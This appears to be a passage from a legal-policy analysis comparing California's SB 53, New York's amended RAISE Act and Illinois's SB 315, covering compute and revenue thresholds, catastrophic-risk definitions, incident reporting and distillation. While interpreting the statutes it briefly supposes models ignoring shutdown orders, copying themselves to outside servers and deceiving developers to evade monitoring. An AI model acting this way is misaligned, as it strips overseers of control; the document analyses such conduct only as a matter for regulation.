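Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was already concerned about academic research, and the Senate committee quoted her warning that the public sector was "significantly lagging" behind industry in resources and talent. The cost threshold would have kept nearly all academic projects outside the definition, and the bill proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to give researchers more capacity. Neither the threshold nor the cluster would have guaranteed that companies kept sharing their largest models. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial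 California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom named Li among the experts he would work with after the veto.

OpenAI argued that regulation belonged at the federal level, according to The Decoder. That objection had little to do with the bill's definition or duties. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic supported it despite some reservations. Newsom didn't adopt OpenAI's argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before requiring safety protocols.

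## California's SB 53: frontier models and catastrophic risk

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the training-cost test and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It also replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk".

### From foundation model to large frontier developer

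The final text of SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be broadly trained and general, so a weather-forecasting model that SB 1047 could have covered would fall outside SB 53, however large it was.

Compute used for later modifications counts toward the threshold, so a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 more on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The statute doesn't specify whether generating synthetic training data counts, while the European Commission's guidelines cover this in some detail.

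The wording is harder to apply when a second company does the later training. Suppose a startup downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more. The result still seems to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, and the startup has used far less than that, so on the natural reading it isn't a frontier developer.

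That reading is sensible for light fine-tuning, but it leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total is above the threshold, though neither company exceeded it alone. The state could argue that the second company must count the first company's compute as its own, but the text is unclear on this point.

Legislative staff also misstated the unit. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total number of operations. That speed is a million times the one at which SB 1047 would have started regulating computing clusters.

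The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers includes the revenue of affiliates, which are people or companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are controlled by the same owner. A laboratory owned by a search company therefore counts its parent's revenue, but one with a large minority investor counts the investor's revenue only if the stake amounts to control, a term the statute doesn't define.

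Revenue from any business counts, so a carmaker that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer even if it had never sold any AI. A startup that had raised $5 billion from investors but had little revenue would not be. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer with revenue of $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would become "large" only in January 2028.

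### What each tier must do

| Duty | Frontier developers below the revenue threshold | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic information only | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Also about compliance with its own framework |
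| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report includes the developer's website, the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. The public cannot learn from these details whether the model could help someone make a weapon. In practice, the revenue test therefore determines whether a developer has to publish anything about catastrophic risk.

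SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under that clause. Its employees can still sue over retaliation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 also doesn't make developers liable for downstream harm.

### "Foreseeable and material risk"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer will contribute materially to harm above a certain size by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the statute.

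The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Foreseeable risks presumably include those a competent developer would anticipate, even if the actual developer never looked for them. "Material" could refer to the probability of the harm alone or to its probability and severity together. If testers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model will help someone release a pathogen that kills a million people, the probability is low, but the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A developer could call this risk immaterial, and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

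In July 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, complained that the definition was vague and left room for subjective judgments by whistleblowers and regulators. The complaint was partly right, but the vagueness is less risky for developers than it sounds because large developers set their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the ban on false statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A bigger problem may be that a company can choose a very lenient interpretation.

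The four activities cover most of a model's life cycle. "Storage" matters because a developer that secures its model's parameters poorly may contribute to an attack by whoever steals them. "Use" includes running the model inside the company, before any customer has access.

### "Materially contribute"

The developer's activity doesn't have to be the sole or main cause of the harm. Even if a terrorist makes every decision and carries out the attack, the model can have contributed materially by solving a problem that had stopped the terrorist's work. Correcting the grammar in a ransom note presumably wouldn't be enough. The statute gives no guidance on how much help counts in cases between these two.

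SB 1047 used "materially enabled", which is arguably narrower than SB 53's "materially contribute". If a skilled chemist could have made a weapon without the model but finished two months sooner with it, the model may have contributed to the attack without enabling it. Whether saving two months is material would depend on the facts, such as whether police would have found the chemist in that time.

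### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

An attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 others probably exceeds the casualty threshold, since the total is 55, but the statute doesn't expressly state that deaths and serious injuries are added together. It also doesn't define serious injury, so it is unclear whether severe psychological trauma counts.

The $1 billion threshold applies to damaged or lost property, tangible or intangible. That should include stolen cryptocurrency and perhaps destroyed data. A clause excludes lost equity value, so if a cyberattack ruins $300 million of equipment and reduces the victim's market value by $20 billion, only the $300 million counts. Lost wages and sales are harder to classify. A week-long power cut could cost a region billions while damaging very little property, and a developer might argue that the outage fell below the threshold.

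### "Single incident"

The July text referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups objected that this phrase was contradictory and greatly expanded the bill. The final text keeps only "single incident" and does not define it.

The change matters most for harm that builds up through repetition. If a model operating by itself stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over six months, the $2 billion theft would clearly have been a scheme under the July text. Under the final text, a developer could argue that it was 200,000 incidents, while a prosecutor could argue that it was one because one model followed one plan. A pathogen released at three airports on the same morning would be easier to treat as a single incident.

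### What the model must do

The first kind of conduct listed is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The statute doesn't specify which expert to compare the model with. A model might match a graduate student at planning laboratory work but fall well short of someone who has spent 20 years growing viruses, and that level of skill could be enough to help a novice.

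The three categories don't cover help with conventional weapons. If a model gave someone expert help with a truck bomb that killed 200 people, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but the help wouldn't fit any of the categories.

The second kind covers cyberattacks, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to write the code for an attack on hospitals, but chose the targets itself and checked each step, its supervision would probably put the attack outside the definition, even if hundreds of patients died. The attack would be much more likely to qualify if the gang gave one instruction and left the model to do the rest.

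Many cases fall in between. For example, one operator might approve 500 of a model's commands an hour without understanding most of them. The word "meaningful" suggests that rubber-stamping isn't oversight, but a developer would have to decide how much attention is enough.

The reference to crimes is also hard to apply to a model because murder depends partly on the killer's state of mind. The test is whether the conduct would have been a crime if a human had committed it, but SB 53 doesn't specify what that human intended. Suppose a model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and releases a gas that kills 60 people. A person who made the same honest mistake wouldn't be a murderer, so the accident seems to fall outside the second category, although the legislature's findings mention malfunctions as a source of catastrophic risk.

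The third kind is evading the control of the developer or user. The plant accident would qualify if the model had ignored an operator's order to shut down. A model that copied itself to an outside server would also qualify. It is less clear whether a model evades control when a user tricks it into breaking its developer's rules. The developer has lost some control, but the user evaded that control, and the model may simply have followed instructions.

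The Chamber of Progress called evasion of human control a highly abstract risk that created uncertainty for companies. The requirement for large-scale harm addresses part of this objection, since evading control isn't enough by itself to count as a catastrophic risk. But the requirement doesn't help a developer decide what "control" means.

### The exclusions

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. SB 1047's equivalent exclusion covered information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably obtain. SB 53 does not mention an ordinary person, so a method described in an obscure scientific journal might count as public even if few people could find or follow it.

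The exclusion applies only if the information is already public in a "substantially similar form." Suppose 40 published papers each contain one step of a dangerous procedure, and a model puts the steps in order, fills in the missing details and explains what to do when one fails. The resulting guide isn't public, even though each fact in it may be. The Assembly committee drew a similar distinction between a search engine that points people to information about pathogens and a model that synthesizes the information and guides them. A developer also can't rely on other chatbots already giving out the same guide, because those are foundation models too.

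Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military strike planned with a frontier model. The exclusion doesn't mention state or foreign governments.

The last exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. It adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure companies whose models run inside other firms' products.

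### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's parameters without authorization, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
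- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

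Under SB 53, theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model becomes reportable if it injures even one person, so a reportable incident can be far smaller than a catastrophe. But a theft doesn't have to be reported until someone is hurt, and by then the copied parameters could be anywhere. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that is reportable without harm.

The second kind is hard to apply. If a terrorist used expert help from a model to make a nerve agent and the attack killed three people, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, because the harm never reached the threshold. A regulator could answer that the weapon was the danger the definition described and that luck kept the death toll down.

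The law's whistleblower chapter defines these terms more broadly. Its definitions refer to foundation models instead of frontier models, and they count the theft of model parameters as an incident if it results in property damage or loss. For example, a safety researcher at a frontier developer might find that one of its small models, trained with 10^24 operations, can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company would not have to assess that model under its framework, but the law would protect the researcher for reporting the danger to the Attorney General.

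SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The bill's July text had protected employees of every kind, along with contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

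### What changed between July and September

SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded it to require transparency from the largest AI companies, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill's definitions then changed twice in two months.

| | Text of 8 July | Committee amendments, mid-July | Text of 5 September, later enacted |
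|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained a foundation model above 10^26 operations | Also had revenue above $100 million | Two tiers, with the upper one above $500 million |
| Models whose risks count | All the developer's foundation models | Same | Frontier models only |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts or assists | Same | Model acts without meaningful human oversight |
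| "Dangerous capability" | Separate term | Separate term, with thresholds to disclose | Folded into catastrophic risk |
| Changes to scope | Attorney General, by regulation | Same | Department of Technology recommends; legislature decides |
| Maximum civil penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

Cutting the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 widened the definition, while most of the later changes narrowed it. The committee's explanation of its July amendments doesn't mention this change.

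The committee said it added the revenue test to spare smaller startups. It took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. By September, the bill had raised the figure to $500 million, but it gave developers with less revenue lighter duties instead of a complete exemption.

"Dangerous capability" had meant a model's capacity to do any of four things, including assisting in a cyberattack. The trade groups complained that the bill used three overlapping terms for similar dangers and that existing software could already assist in cyberattacks. Merging the terms simplified the law, but it also removed the word "assist", which excluded most attacks in which a human stays in charge.

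The July amendments would have required developers to report an incident whenever a model first reached a danger threshold they had set themselves. The enacted law does not include this requirement. The state may still learn that a model has reached a threshold from a transparency report or a summary of internal risk assessments, but the developer does not have to report it as an incident within 15 days.

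The most important change for scope was probably the switch from foundation models to frontier models. Under the July version of the bill, training one model above 10^26 operations brought all of a company's foundation models into scope, and the company had to explain why it left any of them out of its safety protocol. That version would therefore have covered a small model that a leading laboratory distilled from its largest one, while the enacted law covers the small model only if it exceeds 10^26 operations itself.

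A second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a September hearing, attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025) says more bluntly in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weakened after industry lobbying.

### The California Report's advice

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the group's report, appeared in June 2025. It didn't endorse any bill but gave detailed advice on how a law should select the models and developers it covers, and the committee quoted much of that advice.

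Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds, if legislators used them at all, might work best as an "initial filter" to find developers that deserved closer scrutiny. They thought compute might be the most attractive of the cost-based measures. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) omits the restriction to cost-based measures, which makes the endorsement sound stronger than it was.

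SB 53 uses compute as its first filter and revenue as its second. Revenue determines which of the remaining developers get the heavier duties, without anyone first examining what their models can do.

The report had advised against this kind of test because thresholds based on a developer's size could miss small companies with powerful and risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could cover huge companies from other industries that were only exploring AI. The committee nevertheless cited the report's doubts about compute as its reason for adding the revenue test.

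The second warning barely applies to SB 53, because a huge company is covered only if it also trains a model above 10^26 operations. The first is more serious. A startup with billions in funding could train one of the world's most capable models and release it without publishing a risk assessment, because it had few customers the year before. A test based on spending would cover that startup. The best defense of the revenue test is that it identifies the companies that can afford the paperwork, and the startup must still report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk.

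Bommasani and colleagues also urged policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The exclusion for public information follows this advice. The industry groups argued in July that the bill as a whole did not, since criminals already used computers for ransomware attacks. Removing assistance with cyberattacks from the bill largely met that objection, but it may have gone too far, because a model can make a human attacker much more dangerous than a search engine can.

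Finally, the report advised making thresholds easy to change and the measure itself easy to replace. The July bill followed this advice more closely than the enacted law does. It would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, though not to include poorer developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers might pose substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to propose a remedy to the legislature. The enacted law replaced the rulemaking power with annual recommendations and dropped the duty to propose a remedy.

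The trade groups had objected to giving one official "unfettered" authority over who was covered, and it is reasonable to want elected legislators to decide that. But this causes delay, because a recommendation has no effect until both houses pass a bill and the governor signs it.

### Too narrow?

In their September letter, the trade groups argued, as safety advocates might, that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size", because small companies could build models as dangerous as those of large ones. They also claimed that the bill covered models above 10^26 operations only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, overlooking the lighter tier of requirements for developers with less revenue. But their main point is right, as the legislature acknowledged in its findings.

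Supporters replied that the law should start with the companies most likely to build dangerous models. Anthropic told the committee that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the limited scope, provided California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. This is a fair defense of a first law, but it gets weaker each year that the definition stays the same.

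The Chamber of Progress proposed a threshold based on what models can do and how people use them, and criticized SB 53 for its "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". That threshold was in SB 1047; the July text of SB 53 had no cost threshold. The group's broader criticism still applies, because SB 53 doesn't select models by capability.

An advantage of using compute is that companies know it before training. Capability matters later under SB 53, when large developers test their models against thresholds they set themselves. These thresholds may vary widely between companies, and SB 53 gives the state no power to set a common one. In comments on a draft of the California Report, the Institute for Law & AI conceded that models don't change category when they cross some "talismanic number", but pointed out that governments draw such lines in every other field.

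The definition excludes slow or scattered harms. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed 60 patients in separate cases over a year, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and giving bad advice isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct. Discrimination, lost jobs and political manipulation are excluded for similar reasons, although the committee's account of AI risks includes job losses and propaganda.

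One reply is that harms outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk need different rules, because a plan for preventing a pandemic isn't much use against biased hiring software. The narrow definition also limits how much other law SB 53 displaces. The statute overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city could still pass an ordinance on biased hiring. But a frontier developer can comply fully with SB 53 without studying the harms its model is most likely to cause.

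### Updating the definitions

The definitions appear unchanged since the law was enacted. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge how well it worked. He said third-party audits, which legislators had removed from the bill, might return under California's next governor.

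The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It invited public comments on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer until 1 June 2026, through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. In August, the state register California Agency Reports listed no completed report under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

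The department has to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These factors closely follow the California Report. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers tell early whether they are covered, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because companies often keep their training compute secret. A private company's revenue can also be hard for outsiders to check.

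The department could have reason to raise or lower the compute threshold. Raising it would address the "scope creep" that Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of, as cheaper computing lets more companies pass 10^26. But the Assembly committee expected more efficient training to reduce the compute needed for a catastrophically dangerous model, which would be a reason to lower it. The statute's wording better supports raising it, since the department's task is to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier".

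The law doesn't require the department to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators can amend the definition at any time, but no official has to advise them each year on whether 50 casualties is still the right threshold or whether to include attacks that humans supervise.

The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The federal executive order of June 2026 offers little to align with, because it lets an official decide which models count.

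## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

The RAISE Act that takes effect in January 2027 has little in common with the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. California's SB 53 still covered only whistleblowers and public computing at the time, so the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, worked largely from SB 1047. California enacted SB 53 in September. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), replaced much of the New York bill with language from SB 53 but kept several important provisions.

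### Before and after the amendment

| | Passed June 2025 | Amended 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Any AI model above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in computing | Foundation model above 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Distilled model | Covered if its parent met both tests and its own computing cost more than $5 million | Covered only if it exceeds 10^26 operations itself |
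| Developer with the main duties | Had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates |
| Other frontier developers | No duties | Lighter duties |
| Harm | "Critical harm": at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
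| Dangerous models | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Theft of a model's parameters | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Readers can easily look up the wrong version of the RAISE Act. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, describes the Act as prohibiting deployments that pose critical-harm risks, but only the original text, in the left-hand column, does so. Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment postponing the Act to 2027 eight days after that date, so, read literally, the original Act and its ban were in force for about a week.

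The total-spending test added nothing for most companies. An ordinary frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million, so any company that had trained one passed the test automatically. The test could only make a difference for a company whose frontier models were all distilled from larger ones.

Replacing spending with revenue changed which companies have the main duties. A startup that spent $150 million training a model and earned $40 million the year before would have had all the duties in the June text. Under the amended Act, it has only the lighter duties it has in California, and the main penalty clause doesn't apply to it. A company with $2 billion in revenue that spent $80 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would not have been covered by the June text, but now has the full set of duties.

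The amendment to New York's RAISE Act dropped the cost test and added a lower tier, so every company that trains a foundation model above 10^26 operations now has some obligations. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) concludes that the amended law applies to fewer developers, which may be right for the heavier duties alone.

California's harm definition is broader in some ways than the one it replaced. It requires roughly half as many casualties, adds models that evade control, and drops a clause limiting which attacks by other people count. Under the June text, such an attack counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The amended Act requires only a material contribution,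 so an attack that no safeguard could have stopped can still count.

The new definition is narrower in other respects. It adds a single-incident requirement and an exclusion for public information. The June text also covered autonomous conduct amounting to any crime in New York's penal law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended list includes only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. If a model running a factory took a reckless risk that killed 120 people, the conduct might resemble manslaughter, which the June text covered and the amended list omits.

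The June text defined deploying a model to include using it, so the ban on dangerous deployment also covered a dangerous model that a company kept for its own staff, unless they were only developing or testing it. The amended Act counts a model as deployed only when third parties get access. For internal use, it requires large frontier developers to assess the resulting catastrophic risk and send summaries to the state.

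### The distillation clause

The bill the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The smaller model also counted as a frontier model if its own computing cost more than $5 million and the larger model had used more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

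The smaller model didn't have to meet any compute threshold. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at the speed the European Commission assumes in its worked example, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the state laws' current threshold.

Judging by its wording, the clause exists because a distilled model can be far more capable than its own training compute suggests. A company could train a $200 million model, keep it in-house, and sell a cheaply distilled copy that was nearly as capable. Without the clause, only the in-house model would count as a frontier model.

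When New York State Senate sponsors introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, the bill counted every model distilled from a large frontier model as a frontier model, regardless of cost. The $5 million figure appeared in the definition of "large developer", which required a company to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that amount. By June, the bill also had a $5 million minimum for distilled models. A leading laboratory with a 10^24-operation distilled model costing about $1.1 million would have had to treat it as a frontier model under the March text but not under the June text.

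The June text also narrowed the calculation by counting only the cost of the "final training run". In the example from the discussion of EU law, a developer has a large model write five trillion tokens of private text and then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on that text. At the same prices, writing the text would cost about $11 million and the training run about $700,000. If only the training run counts, the small model's cost is well below $5 million. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, count the computation used to write the text.

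The clause would also have done little about companies that distill someone else's model. An outsider that spent $6 million imitating a leading laboratory's chatbot could have produced a frontier model, but it would have had no duties under the Act until it had spent more than $100 million on such models and become a large developer. In practice, the clause would mostly have affected small models from companies the Act already covered.

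Even for those companies, the bill's definition was open to dispute. A small model might equal its parent at virology and be much worse at everything else, and the bill didn't specify whether their capabilities would then count as "similar". A model distilled from another distilled model was outside the definition, since the parent had to meet the 10^26 and $100 million tests itself. A model trained by reinforcement learning, with a larger model grading its answers, was probably outside it too, because reinforcement learning isn't supervised learning.

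These are reasons to redraft the clause, but they don't seem strong enough to justify dropping it. Under the amended Act, a large frontier developer can release a distilled model that is almost as capable as its flagship without publishing a transparency report for it or including it in its framework. If someone steals the distilled model and uses it to kill people, the theft isn't a critical safety incident, because that term refers only to frontier models.

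There may be an exception for a small model made by cutting parts out of a large one and training what remains, as developers sometimes do. The Act counts the original training run together with later "material modifications" to a preceding model, so the large model's compute would arguably count toward the total. It would not count for a small model trained from scratch on the large model's answers.

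California's legislature acknowledged a gap in its law when it found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. New York's legislators wrote ten findings into the amending bill but did not include that one.

### Arguments about the change

When Hochul signed the original bill, she objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

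This criticism is reasonable for some of the duties but less convincing for the definitions. The bill required developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards" and hold back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk", without defining either phrase. But the June text gave numbers for compute, cost and harm, and the California wording that replaced it also leaves many terms undefined, including "foreseeable and material" and "single incident".

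The sponsors had defended the original bill by pointing to what models could already do. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cites OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. In a statement published by the New York State Senate (2025), Gounardes asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags.

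The seatbelt comparison fits the June text better than the negotiated law. A seatbelt rule requires manufacturers to install seatbelts, while the amended RAISE Act is closer to requiring large manufacturers to publish a seatbelt policy and follow it. That still has some value, since outsiders can criticize a weak policy and the attorney general can sue a company that ignores its own. But a company can comply fully and still release a model that the sponsors' original bill would have kept off the market.

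Companies gain most from uniformity, because a developer that has assessed a model for catastrophic risk in California can use nearly the same assessment in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also points to the lower penalties and the extra time to prepare. The arguments over the revenue test repeat those over SB 53. People worried about safety could use the trade associations' complaint about judging developers by size against New York's amendment, because the June text would have imposed the full duties on a well-funded startup with few customers.

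Uniformity also has a drawback for the public. A harm that falls outside California's wording now falls outside New York's too, whereas two independently written definitions might have covered different dangers. The definitions may also diverge, because if California's legislature revises its thresholds, New York's will stay the same unless its own legislature acts.

There was little resistance in the legislature by the end. AI Law Wiki records that the amending bill passed the Senate 58 to 1.

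### What New York kept

The amended Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A chatbot that New Yorkers can use over the internet is presumably deployed there in part. But New York's rules on internal use probably don't apply to a model that a company trains and runs entirely in another state and never releases, even though the public has the least information about internal use.

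The amending bill also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and the Empire AI consortium, which provides shared computing for research (New York State Senate, 2026). California's revenue test includes all of an organization's income, and many big universities take in more than $500 million a year. Without an exemption, a university that trained one model above 10^26 operations could become a large frontier developer. The June text had exempted accredited institutions in any location, but the new wording covers only those in New York.

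The most important addition is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can adopt regulations to implement the Act. It can also consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions.

New York's office can't rewrite the definitions either, because the 10^26, $500 million and 50-casualty figures are in the statute. From 2028, the office is to recommend changes to the Act in an annual report. But it could plausibly use its rulemaking power to explain terms the legislature left undefined. A rule on whether a long series of thefts by one model counts as a single incident would give developers more guidance than the present text does. A developer might object that such a rule changed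 the law instead of implementing it, and a court would have to decide.

Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of filers, so outsiders will be able to see which developers accept that they meet the definition. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

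New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because the two states define an incident the same way, a developer subject to both laws will in practice have to decide within three days whether to report to both.

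The June text treated a company that bought all the intellectual property in a frontier model as the model's large developer, with the corresponding duties. The amended Act has no equivalent provision. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained such a model or begun to, so a company that buys a model without training it further or acquiring the firm that trained it seems to fall outside the definition.

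### Illinois copies the template

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. At the signing, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from Illinois Senate Democrats that its aim was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls SB 315 the third state law built on "the same core regulatory template".

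Illinois legislators had considered other wording. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a separate bill by Representative Kimberly Du Buclet, took its title from California's law and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute. One bill repeated California's finding about models behind the frontier. Another was closer to New York's June text and included crimes committed by a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention".

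The definition of catastrophic risk in Illinois's enacted law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches New York's word for word, including the three exclusions. The four kinds of critical safety incident also match. New York's Act penalizes anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but it defines only large frontier developers. Illinois copied this mistake, imposing the same penalty without defining the term.

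The law's $500 million threshold applies to the total annual revenue of the developer and its affiliates, from any business. News reports have described this test imprecisely. The Daily Herald, for example, describes the law as covering models that generate more than $500 million a year.

A few small differences in wording could matter:

- **Frontier developer.** New York and California include a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. Illinois drops those words and covers anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, with enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that has just started a large run is probably covered in all three states, but the Illinois text is less explicit about it. It also ties the compute less clearly to the person who used it, which gives a startup that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model a little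 more to worry about.
- **Deployment.** Giving a third party access mainly for "researching" a model doesn't count as deployment in Illinois. New York's exception mentions only developing and evaluating. An outside academic who studies how a model reasons, without testing it for the developer, fits more easily within the Illinois exception.
- **AI model.** California's definition, in Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, is identical to New York's. Illinois doesn't define "artificial intelligence model" at all. It borrows a definition of "artificial intelligence" from a state law on digital voices and likenesses.

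Illinois also copied a sentence from California's law that New York left out. The sentence encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that aren't frontier models, which could include a dangerous distilled model. It doesn't quite fit the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, which refers to a frontier model, but the intention is clear enough, and a developer that wanted to report could do so.

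The Illinois Act makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so Chicago can't pass its own version. The clause mentions only "artificial intelligence frontier models", so a city ordinance on biased hiring software, for example, would probably survive. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, describes the clause as preempting local AI regulation in general.

### Audits that depend on the definition

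From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins says this is the first such requirement in US law. New York's sponsors included annual audits in their March 2025 draft but dropped them before the bill passed.

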